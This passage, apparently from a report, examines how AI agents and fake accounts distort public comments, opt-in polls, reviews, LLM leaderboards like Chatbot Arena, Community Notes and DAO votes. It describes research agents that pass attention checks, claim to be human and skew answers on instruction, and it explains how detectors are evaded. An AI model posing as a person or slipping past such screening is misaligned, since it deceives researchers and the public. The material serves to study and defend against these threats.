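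Such labels can also be less certain than they look. Marcum and Haddad's figure of 6 percent in favour of the grants rule came from a language model's labels. McKenzie reports that a separate analysis of the published comments, by the news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina, found about 1 percent in favour. The difference is about the size of the single campaign of some 2,500 supportive comments, so it could come from how each team treated that campaign or when each downloaded the docket. Both found overwhelming opposition, but on a closely divided rule a five-point difference could change which side appears to be ahead.

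Former officials quoted in the same SEJ item warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, because the APA requires reasoned decisions and outsiders generally can't see how a model reached its conclusion. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking and cites critics who fear that agencies will engage only superficially with comments that a model has read and answered. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network announced a lawsuit to make the government disclose how much it uses AI in rulemaking, after the Education Department appeared to have used it to review and answer comments.

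The objection is stronger for drafting replies than for sorting, because an employee can read any comment and see whether its label is right. It is harder to find what the tool missed. Suppose 50 of 20,000 comments each raise a different significant new point, and the tool recognizes 95 percent of them. Two or three points would then go unanswered. Staff could read a random 500 of the comments that the tool set aside. But even if they found nothing important, by the usual statistical standard they could not rule out that up to 0.6 percent of the set-aside comments were important, or about 120 across the docket. Checking can show that a tool is not badly wrong, but it can't guarantee that the agency has seen every argument.

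### Random samples and citizens' panels

An agency that wants to know what the public thinks can survey a random sample of residents instead of counting whoever writes in. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points if everyone answers. As with Pew's panel, the main protection against agents is that nobody can volunteer. An actor could reverse the consultation of 20,000 with 4,001 entries, but would gain almost nothing by adding 4,001 false addresses to a list of 5 million, because a random sample of 1,000 would include fewer than one of them on average.

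Many people in a real sample don't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. A person the agency selects could also have an AI agent answer, although that would affect only one response. Federal agencies usually need clearance from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions, and getting it can take months.

A citizens' panel gives a smaller random group time to hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, did this for the country's abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Meeting in person makes it hard for an AI agent to take a member's place. It also makes panels too expensive for most rules, and 99 people are too few to measure public opinion precisely.

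An agency can use random samples and panels to measure public opinion instead of counting comments, but it still needs the information in the comments. A random sample of a thousand residents may not include anyone who repairs the kind of boiler that a rule would ban, and a repairer may be the only person who knows that the replacement won't fit. To hear from that person, the agency needs a channel open to anyone, and a firm's AI agents will be able to use it too.

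## Synthetic respondents in opinion polls

A pollster claims to describe a whole population, so one poll showing that people oppose a tax rule can count for more than thousands of comments against it. But random samples are expensive, and many online polls use opt-in panels instead. These panels are vulnerable to synthetic respondents, AI agents that complete surveys while posing as people.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that research on AI in surveys mixes up people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete one survey, and agents that remain undetected in a panel. A pollster who invents the data creates a different problem, because nobody answers the survey.

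| Problem | Example in a poll on the tax rule | Whose view does the entry show? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot help | A café owner on the panel has a chatbot write her reason for opposing the rule | Hers, perhaps with the chatbot's reason |
| An agent completes one survey | A panel member gives the link to an agent and goes for a walk | Nobody's, though a real person holds the account |
| Agents live in a panel | A firm runs 2,000 accounts, whose agents take ordinary surveys until this poll arrives | The firm's |
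| Invented data | The pollster makes up the percentages | The pollster's |

If the panel company made sure that every account belonged to a different person, the firm could not run 2,000 of them. But the café owner could still consult a chatbot, and the other member could still go for a walk. No check on respondents can stop a pollster from making up the results.

### Web polls that anyone can answer

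Some polls have no panel and count anyone who votes. In 2009, *Time* magazine asked visitors to its website to rate candidates for its list of the world's 100 most influential people. Users of the message board 4chan wrote programs that voted repeatedly and put the board's founder, Christopher Poole, in first place. They also ordered the names below his so that the first letters of the top 21 spelled an in-joke. When *Time* added a CAPTCHA, they continued by hand. They did this without AI, even though setting the order of 21 names takes far more control than reversing a majority.

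Serious surveys have the same weakness if anyone with the link can answer. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and was expected to attract about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A jump that large is easy to notice, so an actor who wanted to change a poll would add far fewer respondents and would need each one to look ordinary.

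### What Westwood's agent could do

Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent to test whether a language model could pass for an ordinary respondent. For each survey, the model received a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, drawn roughly in proportion to the US population. It also kept a memory of its earlier answers. An 88-year-old persona who reported three children later said that she spent no time at children's sports because her children were grown.

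Attention checks are questions with an obvious right answer, which pollsters use to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood had an AI agent answer 20 of them as each of 300 personas, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. The agent also declined 97.7 percent of the tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. When asked whether it was human or a language model, it gave the human answer every time.

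Westwood then turned the personas into a bloc with one added instruction, which told them to give answers favourable to one party but to report their own party accurately.

| Answer | No instruction | Favour Democrats | Favour Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of President Trump | 34% | 0% | 98% |
| Would vote Democratic in 2028 | 56% | 99% | 3% |
| Would vote Republican in 2028 | 38% | 1% | 97% |

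The personas kept their stated party, so a pollster checking that the sample had the right number of Republicans would have noticed nothing wrong. Similarly, an instruction never to answer negatively about China cut the share of personas naming China as America's main military rival from 86 to 12 percent.

Without any instruction (first column), the personas favoured the Democratic candidate by 18 percentage points. The personas included somewhat more Democrats than Republicans, so this isn't a clean measure of the model's own lean. But if agents working only for the survey fee answered this way, 178 of them would be enough to overturn a Republican lead of 51 to 49 in a poll of 1,600, compared with 33 instructed agents.

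Agents can also distort a survey by guessing its hypothesis. Westwood repeated an experiment that asks whether the United States should strike a country described as a democracy to only some respondents. In an earlier study of people, 41 percent supported the strike when the country was described as a democracy and 50 percent when it was not. Among the agent's personas, support was 23 and 57 percent. The agent had usually worked out the hypothesis, and its answers exaggerated the effect. A campaign that tested its messages on such respondents would think the messages were far more persuasive than they are.

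Polling averages give some protection, since one odd poll barely moves them. Westwood simulated an attacker who reached five polls in a series of ten, each with 1,500 respondents. Adding fewer than 30 respondents to each of the five was enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. Adding 30 respondents who all favor the same candidate shifts the lead in one such poll by about two percentage points, and doing so in five of the ten shifts the average by about one point. The shift in each altered poll still looks like ordinary sampling error.

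#### Limits of the demonstration

To save time, Westwood took most of the answers directly from the model instead of having the agent enter them on a survey page, although he showed separately that the agent could do this. He also did not compare the personas with a large sample of people. Each persona might look plausible even if the group as a whole looked odd. For example, the personas got 75 percent of state capitals right, which he considers unrealistically good.

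Westwood found that adding 10 to 52 synthetic respondents could have changed the leader in seven national polls from 2024. However, the agent never joined a panel, and the finding doesn't account for the work of creating accounts and getting them selected. He expects polls with open enrolment to be most at risk and thinks polls that sample from address lists are probably immune.

Random selection can multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs. Suppose a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 102,000, about the number of active US workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. Each account has a 1.6 percent chance of selection, so an attacker would need about 2,100 accounts to expect 33 in the poll. The attacker would need fewer if the panel gave places to whoever responded first, because agents can watch for new surveys all day.

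### Passing a survey and surviving in a panel

Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood showed an agent completing a survey it was given, but drew conclusions about agents that stay in survey panels over time. Prolific and its competitor CloudResearch keep a history of each account, check devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent has to pass these checks repeatedly. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, CloudResearch co-founder Leib Litman compares the difference to that between taking money from a piggy bank and taking it from a bank vault.

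They are right about what the experiment covered. But their reply lists the panels' defences without testing them, so it doesn't show how many accounts a determined attacker could keep. Two of the five also have ties to the industry, as Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026.

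Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them to a live survey, to keep fraudsters from using them. His critics also object that he withheld his code and so prevented others from checking his claims, but this is only partly true. Other researchers can check how the model answers attention checks, but not how the whole agent behaves on a real page, which is closer to the point in dispute.

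### How many respondents are agents

The most direct attempt to count agents came from Prolific. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) bought responses from 13 companies and ran them through a detector built by Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the companies and about 16 percent of 400 responses from the other, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

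Even those flagged responses may not have come from language models. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that Gordon's team put through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that most came from old-fashioned scripts. The results could also mean that the detector catches clumsy software but misses good agents. In a trial, however, it identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. The 125 came from five agents run 25 times each, so the trial is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an unfamiliar agent. Prolific paid for the study and has not let outside researchers use the detector. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, says this makes the result impossible to verify.

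Zhang and colleagues measured much higher failure rates with publicly described tests: 6 percent on Prolific, 20 percent on a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. But people at home can also fail by pasting in an answer or looking one up. The people tested in person had research assistants in front of them and less opportunity to do either. The difference between the Prolific rate and the in-person rate of 2.4 percent could also be due to chance, since the Prolific sample had only 200 respondents.

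Respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than other respondents did, which made Mechanical Turk's workers look more tolerant of it than the people surveyed in person. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues removed the respondents who failed. In a commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) conclude that agents are already corrupting the surveys that societies rely on. The tests don't support so strong a conclusion for the better platforms, where Zhang and colleagues think agents are probably rare.

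#### People who use chatbots

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured ChatGPT use without AI detectors by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 consenting Prolific workers to records of the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had materially helped with 1 percent of 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Twenty-one workers (5 percent) accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

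This helps explain why estimates of AI use vary so much. Sixty-eight percent of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had averaged about 1,750 submissions each. Asking people whether they have ever used AI therefore gives a much higher figure than counting affected answers. Estimates also depend on the task and the site. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of chatbot use in written answers from 250 people in mid-2025. They found it in under 10 percent of respondents on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. Nobody had used an agent that operates a web browser.

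More than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved attitudes, preferences or other personal information, which polls are meant to collect. Researchers still paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions. The instructions had clearly prohibited AI in 60 of the cases that were either paid or rejected, and researchers paid for all 60.

The 1 percent figure covers only ChatGPT, although three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. It is also a poor measure of agents operating in panels, since someone who runs a hundred false accounts is unlikely to give researchers their chat history.

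#### People who look like bots

Litman thinks people remain the larger problem. His team investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that had a record of bad data and that other researchers had taken for bots. The team showed these respondents pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, and 96 percent gave the Indian name. It then interviewed some of them by video and found people, often with poor English, who were trying to earn money from surveys meant for Americans. Westwood agrees that the most common kind of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for the reward.

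### Why low prevalence does not rule out an attack

Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, concludes from his company's study that the threat is for now more hypothetical than empirical. That is a reasonable answer to whether a typical academic survey contains many agents, but it doesn't settle whether a firm could change one particular poll.

The prevalence studies mostly observe people who want to be paid, and low earnings won't deter someone who only wants a particular poll result. Low prevalence would be more reassuring if it came from barriers that stop everyone. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of such barriers, since the platforms with the lowest failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents. But Litman's team found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook, and an attacker who buys an established account also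 gets its history.

An attack could also be too small and selective to affect an estimate of prevalence. The 33 respondents needed to overturn a 51 to 49 result would all be in that one poll and would have no reason to appear in a researcher's survey about data quality. In a very close race, even 1 percent of respondents can be enough to change the leader if they all answer the same way. In a poll of 1,600, that is 16 respondents, and 10 would have been enough in the closest of Westwood's seven polls.

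Getting enough accounts into the right poll remains difficult, and skewing one poll may achieve little when people can compare it with many others. A poll on an obscure tax rule is a better target because it may be the only one. None of these studies identified a published poll whose result agents had changed, so the risk is inferred from what agents can do and what an attack would cost.

### Detecting agents

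Agents have become easier to set up since Westwood built his. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of a language model and the software that lets it operate a browser. Some used free models that ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only the electricity. The rest, including commercial products, cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey. Each combination took the same survey 40 times in early 2026, and the researchers compared the results with those of 3,242 people.

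Every combination failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine combinations. The commercial agents and the free ones tended to fail different checks, and one widely used service for detecting automated traffic caught none of them. A pollster therefore needs several kinds of check, although each one adds a risk of rejecting a real person. If five checks each wrongly flagged 1 percent of real people, and their errors were unrelated, together they would flag nearly 5 percent.

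Written answers separated the agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each group of agents was from the average person. All nine groups were much further away in text than in timing or ratings. The free models were furthest away in text but closest in timing. The distances for text may be larger partly because the measure adds up differences over every number, and a text has many more numbers than a rating.

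This seems to conflict with Westwood's finding that his agent wrote plausible answers suited to each persona's education. Both can be true if each answer is believable but the answers as a group are too similar or concentrate on the wrong subjects. That pattern would help a pollster detect agents if the sample contained hundreds of them. It would help much less with 33 agents among 1,600 people, because the distances describe the average of 40 runs and don't show that a single respondent could be identified.

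Keeping the tests secret also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked six experts to build agents that could pass their survey without having seen it, and the tests caught every one. The tests never caught another agent, built by an expert who knew all of them and could practise. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep changing their tests. The finding also gives Prolific a good reason not to publish its detector, though an independent auditor could examine it without making it public.

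### Screening that removes real people

Long before AI agents, opt-in polls had to deal with bogus respondents who gave careless or dishonest answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, compared three ways of removing them from a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people: trap questions, a commercial screening system from CloudResearch, and looking for each respondent in a national file of registered voters.

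Mercer judged each screening method partly by the respondents it left in. He checked whether they agreed with whatever a question proposed, whether they gave sensible open-ended answers, and whether they chose options because of their position in the list. He also looked at how screening changed the survey's estimates of turnout and the presidential vote. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no single method reliably solved the problem.

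Matching respondents against the voter file increased error because it removed valid ones. Real people can fail to match because they have never registered, have recently moved or prefer not to give a pollster their name. They may differ politically from people who do match.

Wrongly removing real people from a poll can change its result as much as adding agents. In the poll of 1,600 with a lead of 32, if a screen deletes 100 real people who favour the leading side by 70 to 30, that side loses 40 more supporters than its opponents and falls behind, even if every remaining entry is real. Westwood raises a similar concern that harder puzzles could exclude people with less education or those answering in a second language.

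Pew ran its survey before browser-operating agents were widely available, so it measures how well these methods deal with bad human respondents. A trap question that catches someone rushing may fail to catch an agent that reads every word.

### Polls with no respondents

Two organisations invented polls during the 2026 US midterm campaign. One of them, the company Median Strategies, admitted in August that it had made up its results. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) reported that at least one news outlet, some websites that collect polls and a political candidate had shared them. According to PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, the New York Times and the poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne had left them out because the company didn't provide basic information, such as who ran it.

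Wedgewood Polls lasted longer because it answered questions. It started publishing in June and raised money from donors to pay for polls. As Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) recount in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, the firm gave FiftyPlusOne two names, and the site confirmed that one of the men had worked in polling. On October 15, Wedgewood supplied what it said were its raw data. FiftyPlusOne investigated the data and asked for comment five days later. Wedgewood then publicly admitted that it had fabricated data.

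By then Wedgewood's numbers had spread widely. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, had been asking seven AI and search services common questions about 63 midterm races. It found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of about 152,000 answers, covering 15 of the races. None of these answers cited Wedgewood's own website. Most cited aggregators that had included its polls, so a voter who asked a chatbot who was ahead could get an invented number attributed to a respectable source. None of the answers that the group reviewed for the Georgia races questioned the pollster.

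People can fake polls without AI. Morris (2026), in *A troubling trend of fake polls*, recalls that the firm Research 2000 faked a daily measure of President Obama's approval for more than a year before anyone caught it. But AI makes it much easier to produce the methodology statements and detailed tables that make a poll look professional. Westwood's personas gave coherent answers to whole surveys, so a dishonest pollster could also have a model generate the raw data, such as 1,600 complete questionnaires. To be sure a poll was real, an aggregator would then need evidence that someone had recruited the respondents, such as confirmation from the panel company.

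## Fake votes in reviews, ratings and rankings

Fake reviews move an average rating most easily when a product has few genuine ones. If n reviews average a stars, the number of five-star reviews needed to raise the average to t is

k = n(t − a)/(5 − t), rounded up.

A product with 200 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 143 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.3, but a product with 20 reviews and the same average needs only 15. If the site rounds to one decimal place, an average of 4.25 appears as 4.3, so 120 fakes would be enough for the first product and 12 for the second. Lowering the rating by half a star takes fewer fakes, because 3.8 is further from one star than from five. A rival could pull the product with 200 reviews down to 3.3 with 44 one-star reviews.

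A site can protect products that have few reviews by starting each one with some imaginary ratings at the site's overall average. With 100 imaginary ratings of 3.8, the product with 20 reviews would need 86 fakes instead of 15. But this holds back good new products, since 20 genuine five-star reviews would raise a new product's average only to 4.0.

### The market for fake reviews

Sellers often get fake reviews from real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Reviewers bought the product, left five stars and got their money back. Ratings and sales rose for a short time. After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the fake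 reviews, but often only after months.

Reimbursing buyers for reviews is bribery rather than a Sybil attack, so identity checks would not stop it. Labels showing that the reviewer bought the product would not stop it either, because the purchase is real. On sites that require a purchase, an AI agent can write the review, but the seller still has to pay for the product, which limits how much agents reduce the cost per review. Agents help more on sites where anyone with an account can review a plumber or a restaurant.

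Two companies have estimated that about 3 percent of the reviews they examined were AI-written. In 2024 the Transparency Company, which investigates fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged that a model had written all or part of 2.3 million. In 2025 Pangram Labs ran its AI detector on nearly 30,000 reviews of popular Amazon products and flagged a similar share. Both companies sell services to combat such text. As with comment dockets, these figures can overstate the number of fakes, because detectors sometimes flag human writing and some genuine reviewers use chatbots.

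### Laws against fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, banned fake reviews in a rule that took effect in October 2024. Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, whether or not an AI model wrote the text. They also may not pay for reviews on condition that the reviews are positive or negative, so the rule covers the Facebook market too. The rule also bans buying fake followers or views to mislead people about a business's influence. A knowing violation can cost more than $50,000, and each fake review can count as a separate violation.

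The rule mainly targets the businesses behind fake reviews and generally doesn't make a site liable just for hosting them. Since April 2025, the UK's stricter Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

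In 2025, regulators relied more on promises and warnings than on fines. Google in January and Amazon in June gave the CMA commitments to act against fake reviews, after investigations under older law. In December, the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking its rule, and cancelled an order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating reviews. A business that posts invented reviews can still be liable, but the cancellation makes liability less likely for the company that supplies the text.

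### Fake stars and the closure of Digg

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share software, can give projects stars, and others treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts involved in fake-star campaigns. Simple scripts can give stars because doing so requires no purchase or written text.

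Digg, a site that ranked links by its users' votes, closed in March 2026, two months after opening its relaunched version to the public. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed "an unprecedented bot problem", according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and bought outside detection tools, but still could not trust its votes, according to the statement in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026).

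The reports that bots made Digg's votes unreliable therefore accurately reflect what the company said, but they don't show how many votes were fake or how many of the accounts were AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. TechSpot (2026) reported that spam meant to improve websites' search rankings flooded the site soon after the relaunch, so many of the bots may have come to post links rather than to vote. Bots were only part of the explanation. Daily Dot quoted the company as saying that it had not found "the right product-market fit", meaning too few people wanted what it offered. A new site with few genuine voters is also easier to overwhelm, for the same reason that a product with 20 reviews is.

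### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two randomly chosen models and votes for the better one. The site fits a score ξ to each model so that the chance of model A beating model B is

e^ξ(A) / (e^ξ(A) + e^ξ(B)).

A high rank brings publicity and can influence funding. People also bet on the ranking. A prediction market on which company's model would be first at the end of January 2026 had a trading volume of $266,000, according to Struct, a site that lists such markets.

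The site hides the models' names until the user has voted, to keep people from just voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that an attacker could recognize a chosen model's answers more than 95 percent of the time. In simulations based on real voting records, 322 votes moved the fifth-ranked model to fourth place and 3,127 moved it to first. Near the bottom, where models had far fewer votes, 381 votes moved a model from 129th place to 125th.

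The attacker in these simulations voted only when the chosen model appeared, so each vote in the climb to first place took about 66 prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that votes on other models help too. If a rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls, and the attacker's model may overtake it without being in that matchup. An attacker who used every vote this way could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

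Huang and colleagues estimated that rigging the ranking would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, nearly all of it for software to recognize the model. They worked with the site's developers, who already had bot detection and were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The developers said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to rig the ranking.

One defence compares each user's votes with most people's preferences. It caught attackers who voted randomly when their model wasn't involved, but not attackers who followed the public ranking in those votes. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

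Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested a wider range of methods on about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 could rise more than ten. Moving up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes, or about 2 percent of the dataset. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. On LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2 percent would be about 100,000 votes.

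Sincere votes can also distort the ranking. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, someone who asks only Hungarian questions and always votes for the better answer will raise its rank. In the researchers' test, this moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. If many people did this together, checking their identities would not reveal the problem, so the site would have to limit how much any one kind of question counts.

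A company can also change the ranking by entering more models, because beating them may help its own model more than it helps rivals. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one competitor from 19th place to fourth. Giving less weight to results among weak models reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

All three studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the live ranking. For their main voting results, Fleisig and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows which models are answering. In their tests, attempts to identify the model were over 80 percent precise for models with public weights but much less reliable for others.

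### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking rewards agreement between people who usually disagree and gives little credit for the number of supporters. The best-known example is Community Notes, on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone if contributors with different views rate it helpful.

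Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the central model, which predicts user u's rating of note n as

r̂(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)f(n).

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i(u) is how generously the user tends to rate. The model infers f(u), the user's position on a scale, from their ratings of other notes. In practice, the scale mostly corresponds to political orientation. The note's position, f(n), shows which end of the scale it appeals to, and i(n) is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and political sympathy. A note needs an i(n) of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

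The software chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier for i(n) than for f(n). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on i(n) works like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If the raters' own values are fixed, the software in effect minimizes

Σ(r − r̂)² + 9i(n)² + 1.8f(n)²

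for each note, where r is the actual rating.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.2 from ten people, based on μ and their generosity, but all ten rate a note 1, leaving a gap of 0.8. If five raters are at 0.5 on the scale and five are at −0.5, f(n) can't close the gap, because it would raise the prediction for one group and lower it for the other. Only i(n) therefore rises, to 0.8 × 10/19 = 0.42, which is just enough for X to show the note.

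If all the raters belong to a bloc at 0.5, the model can attribute much of their support to f(n), where the penalty is lower. The best fit has f(n) = 2.5i(n), so the predicted extra rating is i(n) + 0.5 × 2.5i(n) = 2.25i(n). Since this can't exceed 0.8, i(n) can't exceed 0.36. A bloc of 100 would reach 0.34, and even a bloc of a million would stay below 0.40.

A bloc nearer the middle of the scale could get a note past 0.40, because f(n) explains less of the bloc's support. X therefore also requires a note to have an f(n) between −0.5 and 0.5 and at least four helpful ratings from each side.

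#### Raters who pose as both sides

The model estimates people's views only from their ratings, so one actor can build up accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this with X's published data. Their 100 invented accounts reached positions across most of the scale. Fewer than ten added ratings could lift 7 to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, and 27 to 32 percent of all notes below the threshold, depending on how far apart the accounts were.

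The estimated cost is $30.50 per note, based on ten accounts at $3 a month each for a phone number and 5 cents for each rating. This estimate covers only the central model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes alike, which makes the accounts harder to reuse. A note that becomes visible also attracts new ratings, which may remove it again.

Oddly, the model also allows a "not helpful" rating to raise a note's score. If a note's supporters are all on one side, and someone further out on the same side rates it "not helpful", the model may raise its estimate of how much the note appeals to the other side. It then predicts more support in the middle of the scale, which is what i(n) measures.

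X has since added a defence that works like a random poll. It asks randomly selected contributors to rate notes and can hold a note back if the score from their ratings differs too much from the overall score. If X asked 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample, at a cost of about $3,000.

#### Suppressing notes

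An actor may want to keep accurate notes from appearing. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published algorithm on 10,750 simulated raters. When about 12 percent of them consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, every helpful note stayed hidden and all the published notes were unhelpful. The algorithm normally removes raters who keep disagreeing with the outcome, but there were enough bad raters to change the outcome, so they no longer looked unusual.

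Targeting particular notes takes far fewer accounts. In Laprevotte's tests of X's current system, one established account could suppress 24.4 percent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could get 4.0 percent of their targets published. Laprevotte proposed publishing a note once it has stronger support and weaker opposition than several notes X has already published. Under this rule, X would publish 39 percent more notes and the share of targeted notes suppressed would fall to 5.6 percent, but five accounts could get 17.7 percent of their targets published.

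Community Notes on X faces the same trade-off as new products. X publishes only about one in ten proposed notes, often after most people have seen the post, so waiting for more ratings has a real drawback. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) suggest giving more weight to raters whose judgements better reflect a note's quality. On notes with many ratings, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings for the same accuracy, and simulated attacks moved the scores much less.

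#### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose Community Notes, but people's ratings still determine which notes appear. In a study by X's own team, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that the company's AI writer produced 41 percent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those shown. For 42 percent of posts with a published note, no person had proposed one.

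One company's system therefore writes most of the notes that people see. This does not add votes, and the system's notes must pass the same rating process as everyone else's. However, its developers trained it on past ratings to write notes that raters would find helpful. If it makes a mistake that sounds convincing to both sides, the raters are the main protection, and on many posts nobody has proposed another note.

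That protection would be weaker if raters also relied on AI. Suppose contributors on the left and right, with long records of disagreeing, start asking the same assistant how to rate notes. At first, the bridging model would count their matching ratings as agreement across the political divide, even though the ratings came from one source. The model can discount a bloc whose members have voted alike before, but it has no direct way to detect one that has just formed.

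## Votes in decentralised organisations (DAOs)

Splitting tokens over many addresses adds no votes under token voting, so an attacker needs more tokens to outvote a DAO's members. In the two best-known attacks, the attackers got enough tokens to win a single vote, and neither attack needed AI. AI agents matter more when a DAO tries to count people instead of tokens, or when its members let software vote for them.

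### From proposal to execution

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence in which a member submits a proposal, others discuss it on a forum, and token holders vote. If enough tokens are cast and enough of those are in favour, a program on the blockchain carries out the decision.

Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, has fairly typical rules. Holders of its token, COMP, delegate their votes to an address, which can be their own. According to *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), an address needs 25,000 delegated COMP to make a proposal. Each voter's weight is the number of tokens delegated to them just before voting starts. A proposal passes if it gets at least 400,000 votes in favour and more in favour than against. According to *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024), it then waits in a "timelock" for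 at least two days before the software executes it, which gives members a last chance to react.

Few DAO members vote. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports average participation of about 20 percent in Optimism, 10 percent in Uniswap and under 1 percent in Aave. When turnout is low, a small share of all tokens can reverse a result. Suppose half of all tokens vote, including those of one large holder, and the other votes favour a proposal by two to one. The large holder can defeat it with just over 12.5 percent of all tokens. If only a tenth of all tokens vote, just over 2.5 percent is enough.

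Delegation raises turnout, but it can also give a few delegates a majority of the votes. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* that many DAOs with delegated voting have holders large enough to take control if they became active. Taking control is most tempting when the DAO's treasury is worth more than the votes needed to spend it. DigixDAO's treasury was worth more than all its governance tokens together, and the holders voted to dissolve the organisation and share out the money. That was a legitimate decision by the owners, but a coalition of only some owners could vote to take the money at the others' expense.

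### Beanstalk, 2022

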